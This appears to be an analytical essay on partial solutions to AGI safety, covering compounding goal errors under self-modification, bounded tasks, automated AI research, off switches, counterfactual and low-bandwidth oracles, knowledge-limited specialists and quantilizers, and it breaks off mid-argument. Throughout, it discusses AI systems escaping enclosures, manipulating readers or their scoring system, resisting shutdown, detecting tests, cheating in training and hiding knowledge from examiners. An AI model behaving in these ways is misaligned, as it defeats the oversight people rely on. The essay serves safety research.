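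It also helps explain a remark in MIRI's transcript of the October 2013 strategy conversation. Yudkowsky said that a team able to guarantee a 90 percent chance of success could very probably reach 99.99999 percent with a little more effort. On the formula alone, that improvement requires an error rate about a million times smaller, which seems to need much more than a little effort. His claim is plausible only if the 90 percent comes from something like a proof, which removes whole classes of error at once. He doubted that statistical testing could reach even 90 percent.

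### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

The formula holds only if the errors are independent, nobody corrects them between steps, and every error is permanent. Commenters on Fox and Sotala's post disputed all three assumptions.

One commenter pointed out that errors in self-modification would probably share a cause, namely a flaw in the AI's method of changing itself. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the method is sound, and a 50 percent chance that it has a flaw that corrupts the goals once in 100,000 modifications. After ten million modifications, a flawed method has almost certainly failed, so the chance of survival is 50 percent. Somebody who took the average error rate, one in 200,000, and treated every modification as independent would get a chance of survival below one in a billion trillion. An estimate of 40 percent could therefore describe doubt about whether a design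 is sound at all, which doesn't grow with the number of modifications. Testing wouldn't remove that doubt quickly, because ten clean modifications are good evidence against a flaw that strikes every other time but almost no evidence against one that strikes once in 100,000.

Correction between steps changes the result just as much. If a check catches a share c of the errors before they take effect, the error rate falls from e to e(1 − c). With an error rate of one in a million and ten million modifications, a check that catches 99 percent of errors raises the chance of survival from 0.005 percent to 90 percent, while one that catches a third of them raises it only to 0.13 percent. Over a long enough run, only a very good check can save a design that would otherwise almost certainly fail. It also matters who does the checking. A commenter noted that if the AI checks its own changes, the fault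 may lie in the part that decides what counts as a fault.

Errors might also be reversible. Another commenter argued that the fourth or tenth generation of a system could solve a problem that its first designers had missed. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting sound goals and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of repairing corrupt ones, the goals would be sound about 99 percent of the time in the long run. Without repair, they would almost certainly be lost. But failed predictions correct only an AI's beliefs, so people would have to correct its goals from outside, while it is still too weak to resist or willing to accept the change. And 99 percent isn't reassuring if the AI can do irreversible harm in the remaining 1 percent.

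The error rate might also fall over time, because a careful AI could use its growing abilities to check each change more thoroughly than the last. If the chance of corruption were 1 percent at the first modification and halved with each one after that, the goals would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving an unlimited number of modifications. The commenter who raised this possibility added that the AI would need a source for such caution. An AI that accepted the same tiny risk at every modification would still end up with corrupted goals eventually.

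Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against an AI that rewrites itself a huge number of times while nobody can intervene. One defender of the post accepted this, and said the real disagreement was whether such an explosion would soon follow the first AGI. If the explosion came years later, people could use stopgaps to control weaker systems while others finished a design they could trust. The value of a partial solution also depends on how long it has to last. A safeguard with a 5 percent chance of failing each year has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years and an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. It would be valuable if the full solution were five years away, though a poor permanent arrangement.

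Yudkowsky advised people who wanted to add safety to an existing AI to isolate a subproblem, ask how they could solve it, and ask how they would know that they had. For example, a researcher might try to show that a certain kind of change to a program never alters the part that sets its goals. Yudkowsky expected this approach to develop skill, unlike imagining complete schemes with a 40 percent chance of success. He also predicted that anyone who followed the advice would soon decide that building a new AI was easier. The advice is sound, but solving a subproblem may be progress without making an AI any safer. If an AGI is safe only when four separate parts all work, solving three of them prevents no disasters. People preparing for AGI to arrive early need results that reduce the danger even if the rest of the work is never finished.

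### Safety from the start or safety added later

Whether stopgaps can work depends partly on whether developers can make an AI safe after they have decided how to build it. Yudkowsky thought they almost certainly couldn't. In MIRI's transcript, he says that developers who start with Friendliness can still use whatever methods they like in many parts of the design, but those who start with whatever works probably can't add Friendliness later. He would reuse individual pieces of such a system, but not the whole. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose designers choose a different structure from the start because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be a large, improvised mixture of machine learning and narrower programs, which would offer no such guarantees.

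Steinhardt instead saw a sliding scale, where the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later developers can add it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but much more persuasion, because AI developers have to adopt the design. This tradeoff is important if general AI arrives early, since a safe design won't help if nobody is using it.

Amodei asked how far down the requirement went. If Google used statistical learning to build a visual system as good as a person's, and nobody understood its internal workings in detail, would it be unsafe to include in a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky was basically happy to include it if the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was nervous about learned components that chose actions, and much more so when those actions included changing the AI itself, because he said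 a mistake there could permanently alter the system's purpose. Both sides therefore agreed that many components could be opaque, but disagreed about whether this included the component that controls behaviour.

Steinhardt offered the human brain as evidence that a partial solution could give some safety. No small central part makes the brain's decisions, and damage to one area usually leaves the rest working. Yudkowsky replied that people hardly modify themselves, rating their self-modification at about 2 out of 10. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might be linked, because many dangerous designs would fail for ordinary reasons before they became powerful. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that an unsafe AI could still work.

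The developers of today's language models mostly do add safety later. They first train a network to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The resulting system usually behaves as they intend, which is better than one would expect from Yudkowsky's account of added-on safety. But this doesn't refute him, because he was worried about systems far more capable than their makers, and good behaviour in a weaker system shows little about its goals. Steinhardt's scale has held up well as a description of how to change behaviour, but nobody has shown that it holds for goals.

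### One bounded task instead of good values

By 2017, MIRI had adopted a weaker aim for the first AGI, which was that it could carry out one limited task without doing serious harm. The more ambitious aim was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then act on it. The usual example of a limited task is putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate. This would take remarkable technology but very little knowledge of what makes a human life go well.

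The strawberry task matters because an AGI that could safely do something so difficult might also be able to safely prevent other people from building a dangerous AGI. Humanity could then take its time over the full solution. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected only a few groups to have AGI at first, with between three months and two years before too many others had it as well.

Defenders of the weaker aim think it is far easier, because people have to convey much less about human values. They also expect early AGI to have faults, and would rather discover them in a machine with a narrow job than in one that is deciding the long-term future. The compounding argument also supports them. If a task requires 1,000 self-modifications and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the goals have a 99.9 percent chance of staying intact. They admit that such an AGI would be brittle, because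 its safety would depend on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

Critics object that a task big enough to stop everyone else isn't very bounded. Whoever controlled the AGI would in effect govern the world and would be strongly tempted to use the AGI for other things, and a ban on one kind of computer chip would not work forever. They would rather finish the theory of good values first and publish it, so that whoever builds AGI knows what to aim for. They think the claim that this takes decades is a guess, and that AI itself may shorten the work. Defenders reply that an AGI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would take control of the world just as completely, and would leave people no time to find mistakes in it. They add that if the theory of values turned out to be easy, whoever had completed the bounded task could use it at once.

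The defenders are right about the technical comparison. A narrow task removes most of the problem of choosing goals and shortens the time the goals have to stay stable. Developers would still have to get the goal into the machine and know that this had worked. The critics' objection is mainly political, and it is weaker if the task is less drastic than stopping every rival. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that even the weaker aim was probably too hard to achieve in the time available. But by adopting that aim, MIRI accepted the defenders' claim that an AGI could be safe enough to be useful without having fully good values.

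### What today's AI systems do to the argument

Some of Yudkowsky's premises hold for trained networks. Developers can't read a network's goals, and passing a test proves less if the network can tell it is being tested. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns that current systems can already tell, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

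The idea of a billion independent self-modifications fits much less well. A network in ordinary use doesn't rewrite itself. Its developers train it, test it, release it and then build another one. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments, but they aren't independent, because the same scoring system guides them all and later adjustments can undo earlier ones. The greater danger is a fault in the scoring. Clark points out that cheating is often the most efficient way to succeed in a training environment, so training teaches the model to cheat. Such a fault is present from the start and pushes every step in the same direction. It can do damage without a billion modifications, but developers who find it can correct it and train again.

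The compounding argument applies again if AI systems take over the work of building their successors. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt argued in 2013 that AI below the human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI. That now looks wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May. In one standard test, Claude has to speed up the training of a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training 4 times as fast. A Claude model from May 2025 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and one from April 2026 about 52 times.

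People still choose most of the research directions. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. In 127 sessions where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. But the company sees no guarantee that people will keep choosing the directions. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement". Lermen (2026) cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

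Clark has applied the compounding formula to generations of models instead of single modifications. In The Decoder's account, an alignment method that is 99.9 percent accurate falls to roughly 95 percent after 50 generations and to about 60 percent after 500. These figures are far less bleak than Yudkowsky's because there are few steps, but they depend heavily on the method's initial accuracy. After 50 generations, a method that starts at 99 percent falls to about 61 percent, and one that starts at 90 percent falls to about half a percent. Nobody has measured this accuracy for any real method, and it isn't obvious what one would measure.

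At five new models a year, 50 generations would take a decade, and people could examine each one. If AI systems produced a successor every week, 50 generations would take less than a year. Clark's *Import AI 457* gives an example that hints at what might go wrong at that speed. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents run about 10,000 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. The agents beat the human baseline, but they kept adding components, rarely tried removing any, and poorly understood how the components affected one another. They had a reliable score for whether a change had helped, but no such score exists for whether a model's goals are good. Clark gives a better than 60 percent chance that AI research with no human involvement will be possible by the end of 2028.

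Checking between generations is the main difference between this process and the one Yudkowsky described. At Anthropic, human review is already a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automated reviewer, also Claude, now examines every proposed change. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful for ordinary software, but if it caught only a third of the errors in a model's goals, a method that was 99 percent accurate would still fall to about 72 percent after 50 generations. A model may well overlook faults in its successor that it shares, so the fraction caught could be lower than a third.

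Anthropic says that it is least certain about how alignment would turn out in this situation. The rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors, until people lost control. Or the models could be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed. It adds that people might be unable to tell which was happening. Under the formula, a check that caught nine out of ten errors in goals would raise the 99 percent method's chance of surviving 50 generations from 61 percent to 95 percent, without improving the method itself.

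## How to tell a useful partial solution from a useless or harmful one

Plenty of proposals sound as if they would lower the risk from an early AGI, and a researcher or funder has to judge them before anyone has built the system they are meant for. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the situation such proposals must cope with. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, called such stopgaps "transitional" safety measures. He assumed four conditions:

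- AI has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended self-improvement
- people can't tell what the systems contain or how they work
- the pressure to use them is so strong that people will use them widely
- no adequate solution is ready

The last three describe 2026 well. The first is at most partly met, since people still direct most AI research.

Drexler thought transitional measures could give researchers more time to study long-term control, let them experiment with working systems that might surprise them, and let them apply very capable AI to the problem of managing AI. He proposed stripping a system down to its ability to learn and then teaching it a single specialty.

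He didn't turn the conditions and benefits into a checklist, but most of one follows from them:

1. Does the measure work on systems its inventors did not build?
2. Is it useful when only half finished?
3. Is it cheap enough that a developer in a race will adopt it?
4. Up to what level of capability does it hold, and does it show when it has stopped holding?
5. Does it help with the full solution?
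6. Is it still worth having if AGI comes late?
7. Could it make matters worse?

### What makes a measure useful

The people who invent a safeguard will probably not be the people who build the first AGI, so a safeguard is more useful if it works on AIs its inventors didn't design. In MIRI's transcript of the 2013 strategy conversation, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe. Safety research outside the leading companies could still help if AGI arrives early, because some methods transfer more easily than others. A method that needs a goal system programmers can read won't work on a neural network, but one that needs only the system's inputs and outputs will work on almost any AI. Researchers can now test whether a method transfers by giving another team written instructions and asking them to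 apply it to a model the inventors have never seen.

The value of half-finished work matters because nobody knows when AGI will interrupt it. Suppose one method will be worth 100 units when it is completed in ten years and nothing before then. Another will be worth only 60 by then, but its value grows steadily from the start. If AGI arrives at a random moment during the ten years, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 30 on average. The second is better only if the chance of such an interruption is above 57 percent, so people who expect AGI soon should give this test more weight. Google DeepMind prefers "anytime" measures for the same reason.

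The more a safeguard costs, the fewer developers use it. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 40 percent. An expensive method that removes nine tenths of a developer's risk lowers that chance to 34 percent if only two developers adopt it, while a cheap method that removes half the risk lowers it to 22 percent if all ten do. Drexler wanted researchers to minimise both the cost of safeguards and the delays they cause. He also preferred methods close to what developers already do. For instance, developers already save copies of a system as they work, so going back to an earlier copy as a safeguard takes little extra work.

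Every partial solution has a limit, and its inventors should be able to say roughly where it is. Drexler left open where a low-risk tool becomes a high-risk agent, and acknowledged that the criteria for reliably safe uses were not yet well understood. He also assumed that AI would become able to improve itself before it became dangerous as an agent, or that developers could return to an early, harmless version and proceed differently. Without that assumption, a safeguard has to work against a system that may be trying to defeat it, which is much harder.

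A safeguard is more useful if people can tell when it fails, because they can then stop relying on it. Developers can plant known faults in a system and see how many the safeguard catches. If the share drops from 95 percent to 60 percent with a new model, they learn before an accident that the safeguard is less reliable on that model. But a good score shows only that the safeguard catches the kinds of fault its testers could think of.

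The fifth and sixth tests concern what remains of the work afterwards. A method for finding out what goals a network has would help researchers study the full problem, and would probably be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2060. A filter tuned to one model's typical mistakes would be worthless within a few years. A funder shouldn't reject the filter for that reason alone, since it may be the only thing ready in time, but should be willing to pay less for it.

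Even a measure that does well on all these points may add little to the safeguards already in place. Drexler asked which measures fail independently, which are weak alone but strong together, and which share a way of failing. Two safeguards that each miss one disaster in ten will together miss one in a hundred if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same faults defeat both. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In 2013, Amodei suggested having an AI report what it expected to happen, so that people could spot a plan that ended badly. Yudkowsky replied that this might work unless somebody had also tried to make the AI safer by stopping it from looking more than a year ahead.

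### Goals that are nearly right

An AGI with a nearly right goal could produce a worse future than one with a plainly wrong goal. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, gives an extreme example in which developers give an AGI a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it minimise what it should maximise. It would fill every galaxy it could reach with torment, and a more accurate description would make the result worse. An AGI that wanted only paperclips would not aim to cause suffering. In a milder example, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AGI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness.

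Small errors of this kind do happen. In 2016, an employee of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, a harm that a reply of gibberish would not have caused.

According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody does alignment research, because then no AGI comes near human values. The risk is zero if the research succeeds perfectly, and it peaks somewhere in between, where partial solutions lie.

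Whether a partial solution is useful depends partly on how bad a near miss would be. Let a plainly wrong AGI have a value of 0, a good future 1 and a near miss −k. Suppose a piece of research makes a plainly wrong AGI ten percentage points less likely, a good future eight points more likely and a near miss two points more likely. The research is worthwhile if k is below 4. Someone who thinks a near miss is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good should support the research only if fewer than about one in a hundred of the cases it changes end in a near miss.

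Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AGI that had absorbed most human values might at least avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate suffering minds if that were useful. He also thinks that sanity checks, and having separate teams write out the goal independently, would make a reversed sign less likely. The reversed-sign example also fits present systems poorly. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* observes that the most advanced ones seem much more human than the thinkers behind such scenarios could have expected. A network with many loosely connected tendencies has no single goal whose sign could flip, although its developers could still reverse a score during training.

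The best reply is that many partial solutions don't try to give an AI human values. An AGI that can only put strawberries on a plate is far from the peak of Tomasik's curve. The objection applies mainly to methods that teach an AI what people value, and to badly chosen fallback goals. Nobody knows how common the bad cases are. Muehlhauser wanted to know how many designs worse than a paperclip maximizer lie close to a Friendly one. In MIRI's transcript he gives this as a reason for technical research, since he didn't expect to find out "from a philosopher's chair".

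### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Making an AI obedient doesn't limit what people will ask of it, and may make the worst requests feasible. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AGI without any alignment would be extremely hard to misuse catastrophically, because nobody could get it to carry out a plan. Methods that make an AGI controllable remove this obstacle.

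Current methods for making AI safer can also make it more useful to people who want to do harm. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, often by having people rate the models' answers. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to answer dangerous questions correctly. Training for harmlessness should prevent that, but users keep finding ways around it, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove it cheaply. Correctability, which most safety researchers want, has the same drawback, because people who can repair an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

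At best, a partially aligned AI is aligned enough not to seize power but not flexible enough to carry out somebody else's plan to seize it. At worst, it obeys well enough to carry out one catastrophic request and is still likely to turn against everyone later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match its operators' at one moment from an AI that keeps following its operators as they change their minds. The second is less likely to take over, but it makes long and elaborate misuse possible.

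Obedience may still be a good aim. If a method lowers the risk of AI takeover from 20 percent to 5 and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2 percent to 8, the combined risk still falls from about 22 percent to 13. The method does harm overall only if the misuse risk it adds exceeds the takeover risk it removes, and nobody has measured either quantity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques.

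The risk depends heavily on how many people have unrestricted access to the AGI. If each of them has a one-in-10,000 chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.1 percent with ten people, about 10 percent with 1,000 and 63 percent with 10,000. Restricting access reduces the number of people but probably raises the chance per person, since ten people with sole control of an AGI could use it to rule everybody else.

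For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put much of their hope in measures that lower one risk without raising the other, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess a system before its release, and making companies liable for harm. They also favour research on robustness, which makes an AI's behaviour harder to change with hostile inputs. A funder who supports a method for making AI obedient should ask who will be able to give it orders, and whether anything will stop those people from misusing it.

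### Safety measures that speed up deployment

A visible safety measure may persuade a developer to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. Let r be the chance that the released system causes a disaster without the measure, s the share of that risk the measure removes, and q the chance that the developer would have released the system anyway. If the developer always releases the system once the measure is in place, the risk is r(1 − s) with the measure and qr without it. The measure therefore lowers the risk only if

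q > 1 − s

If adopting a safety measure would make release of the AI certain, a measure that removes nine tenths of the risk is worth having when the chance of release without it is above 10 percent. If the measure removes only a tenth of the risk, that chance must be above 90 percent. The most harmful measures are therefore those that look impressive enough to prompt release but remove little of the risk.

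Drexler's third condition is a reply to this objection. He thought it unwise to assume that people would leave very capable AI unused, given the profits, scientific gains and momentum of competition, so he saw good reason to look for low-risk ways to use it. If q is close to 1, almost any real reduction in risk is worthwhile. This argument is more convincing for the industry as a whole than for a single cautious company, which might wait.

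False reassurance can also do damage after release. Suppose the engineers at a company catch half of all dangerous faults, and an automated reviewer catches a third. If the two work independently, together they catch two thirds. If the engineers stop looking because the reviewer exists, the company catches only a third, down from the half it caught before. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a similar danger, that methods which work but aren't reliable enough could make people careless, though they leave it out of their analysis. Developers can reduce the danger by publishing a measure together with its known failures and keeping the older checks in place.

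### When to reject a doubtful scheme

There is a general argument for being strict with all such schemes. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, expects AGI to turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between. Rejecting a scheme that would have worked delays the benefits, while accepting one that fails could lead to catastrophe. He concludes that, all else equal, researchers should prefer wrongly rejecting a scheme to wrongly accepting one.

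Suppose that wrongly accepting a scheme costs L, that wrongly rejecting it costs D, and that the scheme works with probability p. Accepting it is the better choice if

p > L/(L + D)

If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, p must be above 99.9 percent, and hardly any partial solution will meet that standard.

But this assumes that rejection leads only to delay. Worley takes for granted that somebody will eventually build AGI. If they build it before a better scheme is ready, rejecting this one may lead to the same catastrophe. Suppose an AGI without the scheme has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster, and there is a 90 percent chance that somebody will launch it anyway. Leaving aside any harm from delay, the scheme is worth accepting if its chance of disaster is below 0.9 × 60 percent, or 54 percent. If there is only a 10 percent chance that somebody will launch it anyway,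 the limit is 6 percent.

Worley's caution is therefore right for a developer deciding whether a scheme makes a system safe to launch. It is much less relevant to someone adding a safeguard to a system that others will launch anyway. It is also a poor guide to funding research, because studying an idea that doesn't work wastes only time and money as long as nobody relies on it.

The second part of his argument is useful in all these cases. When researchers must assume something they can't establish, he wants them to choose the assumption that does the least harm if it is wrong. For example, an AI built to discover objective moral facts could go badly astray if there are none, whereas one that leaves the question open could work either way. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that works whether or not the AI is deceptive is better than one that works only if the AI is honest.

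Having outsiders try to break a scheme is the most direct way to avoid accepting a bad one. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that people who invented theories of Friendly AI rarely tried to break them, although computer security researchers do this routinely. Karnofsky thought people would adopt the habit once they took the subject seriously. A funder can speed that up by paying a second team to try to break a scheme before anyone depends on it.

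### A half-finished proof and a rough off switch

The tests give very different results for an incomplete proof that an AI's goals will survive self-modification and for a rough but working way for operators to shut a system down.

| Test | Half-finished proof | Rough shutdown method |
|---|---|---|
| Works on other people's systems | Only if they have the design the proof assumes | Yes, while people control the computers |
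| Useful half finished | No | Yes, against systems that don't resist |
| Cheap to adopt | No, it may require a new kind of AI | Yes, operators already stop systems for repairs |
| Limit, and signs of failure | Unknown until complete; a mistake may stay hidden | Fails if the AI can spread or talk people out of it; drills reveal only mechanical faults |
| Helps with the full solution | Possibly a great deal | Indirectly, by making experiments safer |
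| Worth having if AGI comes late | Yes, if somebody finishes it | Yes |
| Could do harm | Only if people rely on it too soon | Yes, if operators take more risks because of it |

A proof with a missing step doesn't guarantee its conclusion, because that step may be false. Even a finished proof may concern the wrong kind of machine. MIRI's researchers worked on a problem that comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. So an AI that accepts a successor only after proving the successor's reasoning sound can't accept one that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky says in MIRI's transcript that this was never a big obstacle to AI, and that they valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. He thought it entirely possible that the eventual theory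 of AI would never run into it. Such work could matter a great deal in 2060, but it wouldn't prevent any harm if AGI arrived while it was half finished.

Each improvement to a shutdown method is useful as soon as it works. If a faulty system would take six hours to do serious damage, cutting the time operators need to stop it from a day to an hour would prevent most of the harm. Operators don't need to know the system's goals to stop it. An off switch is also harder to misuse than a method for changing an AI's goals, because the most anyone can do with it is stop the system.

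The value of an off switch falls steeply as AI becomes more capable. If operators can cut the power in eight data centres out of ten, they can stop most of the damage from a system that makes no attempt to survive, but they will barely slow down one that can carry on from the other two. Against a system that capable, the switch becomes almost as all-or-nothing as the proof.

An off switch only helps if people are willing to use it. When Amodei said in 2013 that they could always shut an AI off while they were only asking it questions, Yudkowsky asked what they would do if it predicted that shutting it off would lead to the Earth being destroyed in 19 years. Amodei would still have shut it off, because believing the prediction would require very high confidence in the AI's concepts, values and honesty. Steinhardt added that without such confidence it was already dangerous to ask the AI for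 advice. Operators could avoid having that argument in an emergency by agreeing beforehand which events will make them shut the system down, whatever it predicts.

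## Designs that limit the task, the knowledge and the effort

An AI with bad goals can do less harm if it only answers questions, knows only one subject or makes only a modest effort. These designs avoid the problem of giving a machine good values, but their designers have to enforce the limit and still produce a system worth using.

### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. People decide what to do with its answers, but an answer can persuade or trick them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest possible reward by escaping, and can give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer to any question.

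Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

1. People ask for a number that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces its answer.
3. A random device decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer from everybody. This is an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
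5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster maximises on average by reporting its real expectation. One example is −(F − o)². Its average is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)², which is highest when o equals E[F]. Since only erasures count, the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody sees the answer. It gains nothing by tricking readers, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

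Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw a prediction, investors reacted, and the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network's prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead have learned to predict 10.5 for that company, which would have been exactly right because publishing it would have raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

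A prediction meant as a warning needs to ignore its own effects. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that stop coming true once people act on them. In the original design, an erasure rate of 1 percent means that people lose one answer in a hundred and the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The paper proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

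The original design also restricts what people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure without having seen the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. It can still help with subtle questions. For example, it could choose one research project from a list, and people could fund that project alongside a randomly chosen one and reward the oracle according to the difference in results. But safe answers can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, which allows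 32 answers, and their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each, but the oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message unless the designers can verify the first half before requesting the second.

Another way to limit an oracle is to restrict its subject. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles for mathematics, where people can often check the answers. Yudkowsky was comfortable with something similar in the 2013 strategy conversation, saying that people needn't care what produced a proof as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its enclosure.

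The main objection to oracles is that good answers require planning. A system asked how to make an aircraft wing lighter must set subgoals, try options and decide how to use its computing time. Drexler concedes that methods for reasoning from ends to means form a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning. He recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. An oracle trying to give a perfect answer could adopt the same subgoal.

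The counterfactual design meets only part of this objection, because it removes the reward for manipulating readers but an oracle could still gain by taking over the system that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle's enclosure is perfect and that nothing can manipulate the scoring. The design also suits forecasts much better than plans, because nobody can measure how well a plan works unless someone carries it out. If an automatic system carried out the hidden plans to score them, the oracle could again act on the world.

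The proof also assumes that the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers specify. A trained network may have learned some other goal, in which case hiding its answers wouldn't change its motives. Limiting the list of answers is more robust because it works whatever goal the system has. It also transfers easily to other people's systems and is useful immediately. But people have to do everything else themselves, and customers increasingly want AI that acts for them. Neither kind of oracle gives any sign that a particular answer is manipulative.

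### Systems that know only one subject

Drexler's proposal limits what an AI knows. It assumes an AI that can rewrite another AI to improve it by some measure, and uses it to produce the shortest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught. Facts about the world take up space and can be learned later, so the rewriting removes them, without anyone having to understand what is removed. Vocabulary would go, for example, since a system with no specific knowledge can't guess which language its users speak. A plan to deceive a particular company would go too, because it has to contain facts about the company.

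Teachers then give copies of this learner a narrow curriculum that they have checked. They can compress each copy a second time to remove its ability to learn anything else, and restart it from a saved state before every task so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge. People would combine several of these specialists to do useful work. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one specialist discusses and sketches the requirements with users but does none of the engineering. Another turns the requirements into a physical specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the best ones in a catalogue.

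Drexler saw two weaknesses in this. It can be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer from bits of everyday knowledge, and specialist systems that are safe separately could form a dangerous system together.

Today's large models fit his assumption that nobody understands their contents, but they break at least three others. One is the assumption that developers can separate the ability to learn from knowledge. In 2015 he could point out that deep learning already did this, because a compact specification and gigabytes of data produced megabytes of opaque numbers. In a sense it still does, since the code that creates and trains a trillion-parameter network might fit into 100 kilobytes, a twenty-millionth of the network's size of about 2 terabytes. But that code describes an untrained network, which needs an enormous amount of text before it can pick up a new task from a few instructions.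 That text also teaches it languages, facts about people and many descriptions of deception. It isn't clear that anybody could keep the skill and remove the rest.

Drexler also assumed that a specialist would learn its subject from a narrow curriculum. Developers now usually train a general model first and then train it further in a specialty. They use the word "distillation" for training a small model to imitate a larger one, which passes on knowledge instead of removing it.

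Today's systems already act as agents, whereas Drexler expected self-improvement to come before dangerous agency. By the time one of them can compress another AI as he imagined, developers may no longer be able to trust it with the job.

The scheme as a whole is a poor preparation for early arrival because nobody can use it until very capable AI exists, but its simpler parts are more promising. Developers can already start each task with a fresh copy, leave dangerous subjects out of the training data and make systems communicate in narrow formats. Examiners can test a specialist for knowledge it shouldn't have, though a specialist that hides this knowledge would pass.

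### Systems that don't try too hard

Even an AI with wide knowledge and many possible actions might be fairly safe if it didn't search for the best action, because extreme solutions are the most likely to exploit a mistake in its goal. For example, an AI that maximises its profits on the stock market might cause a crash if that paid slightly better than ordinary trading. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises an alternative called a quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher.

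A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random. With 1,000 equally likely actions and q at 1 percent, it picks one of the best ten. If the top-ranked action is secretly disastrous, a maximiser is certain to choose it, the person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it, and the quantilizer has a 1 in 10 chance.

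This hundredfold increase is the largest possible at q = 1 percent. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which can't be negative.

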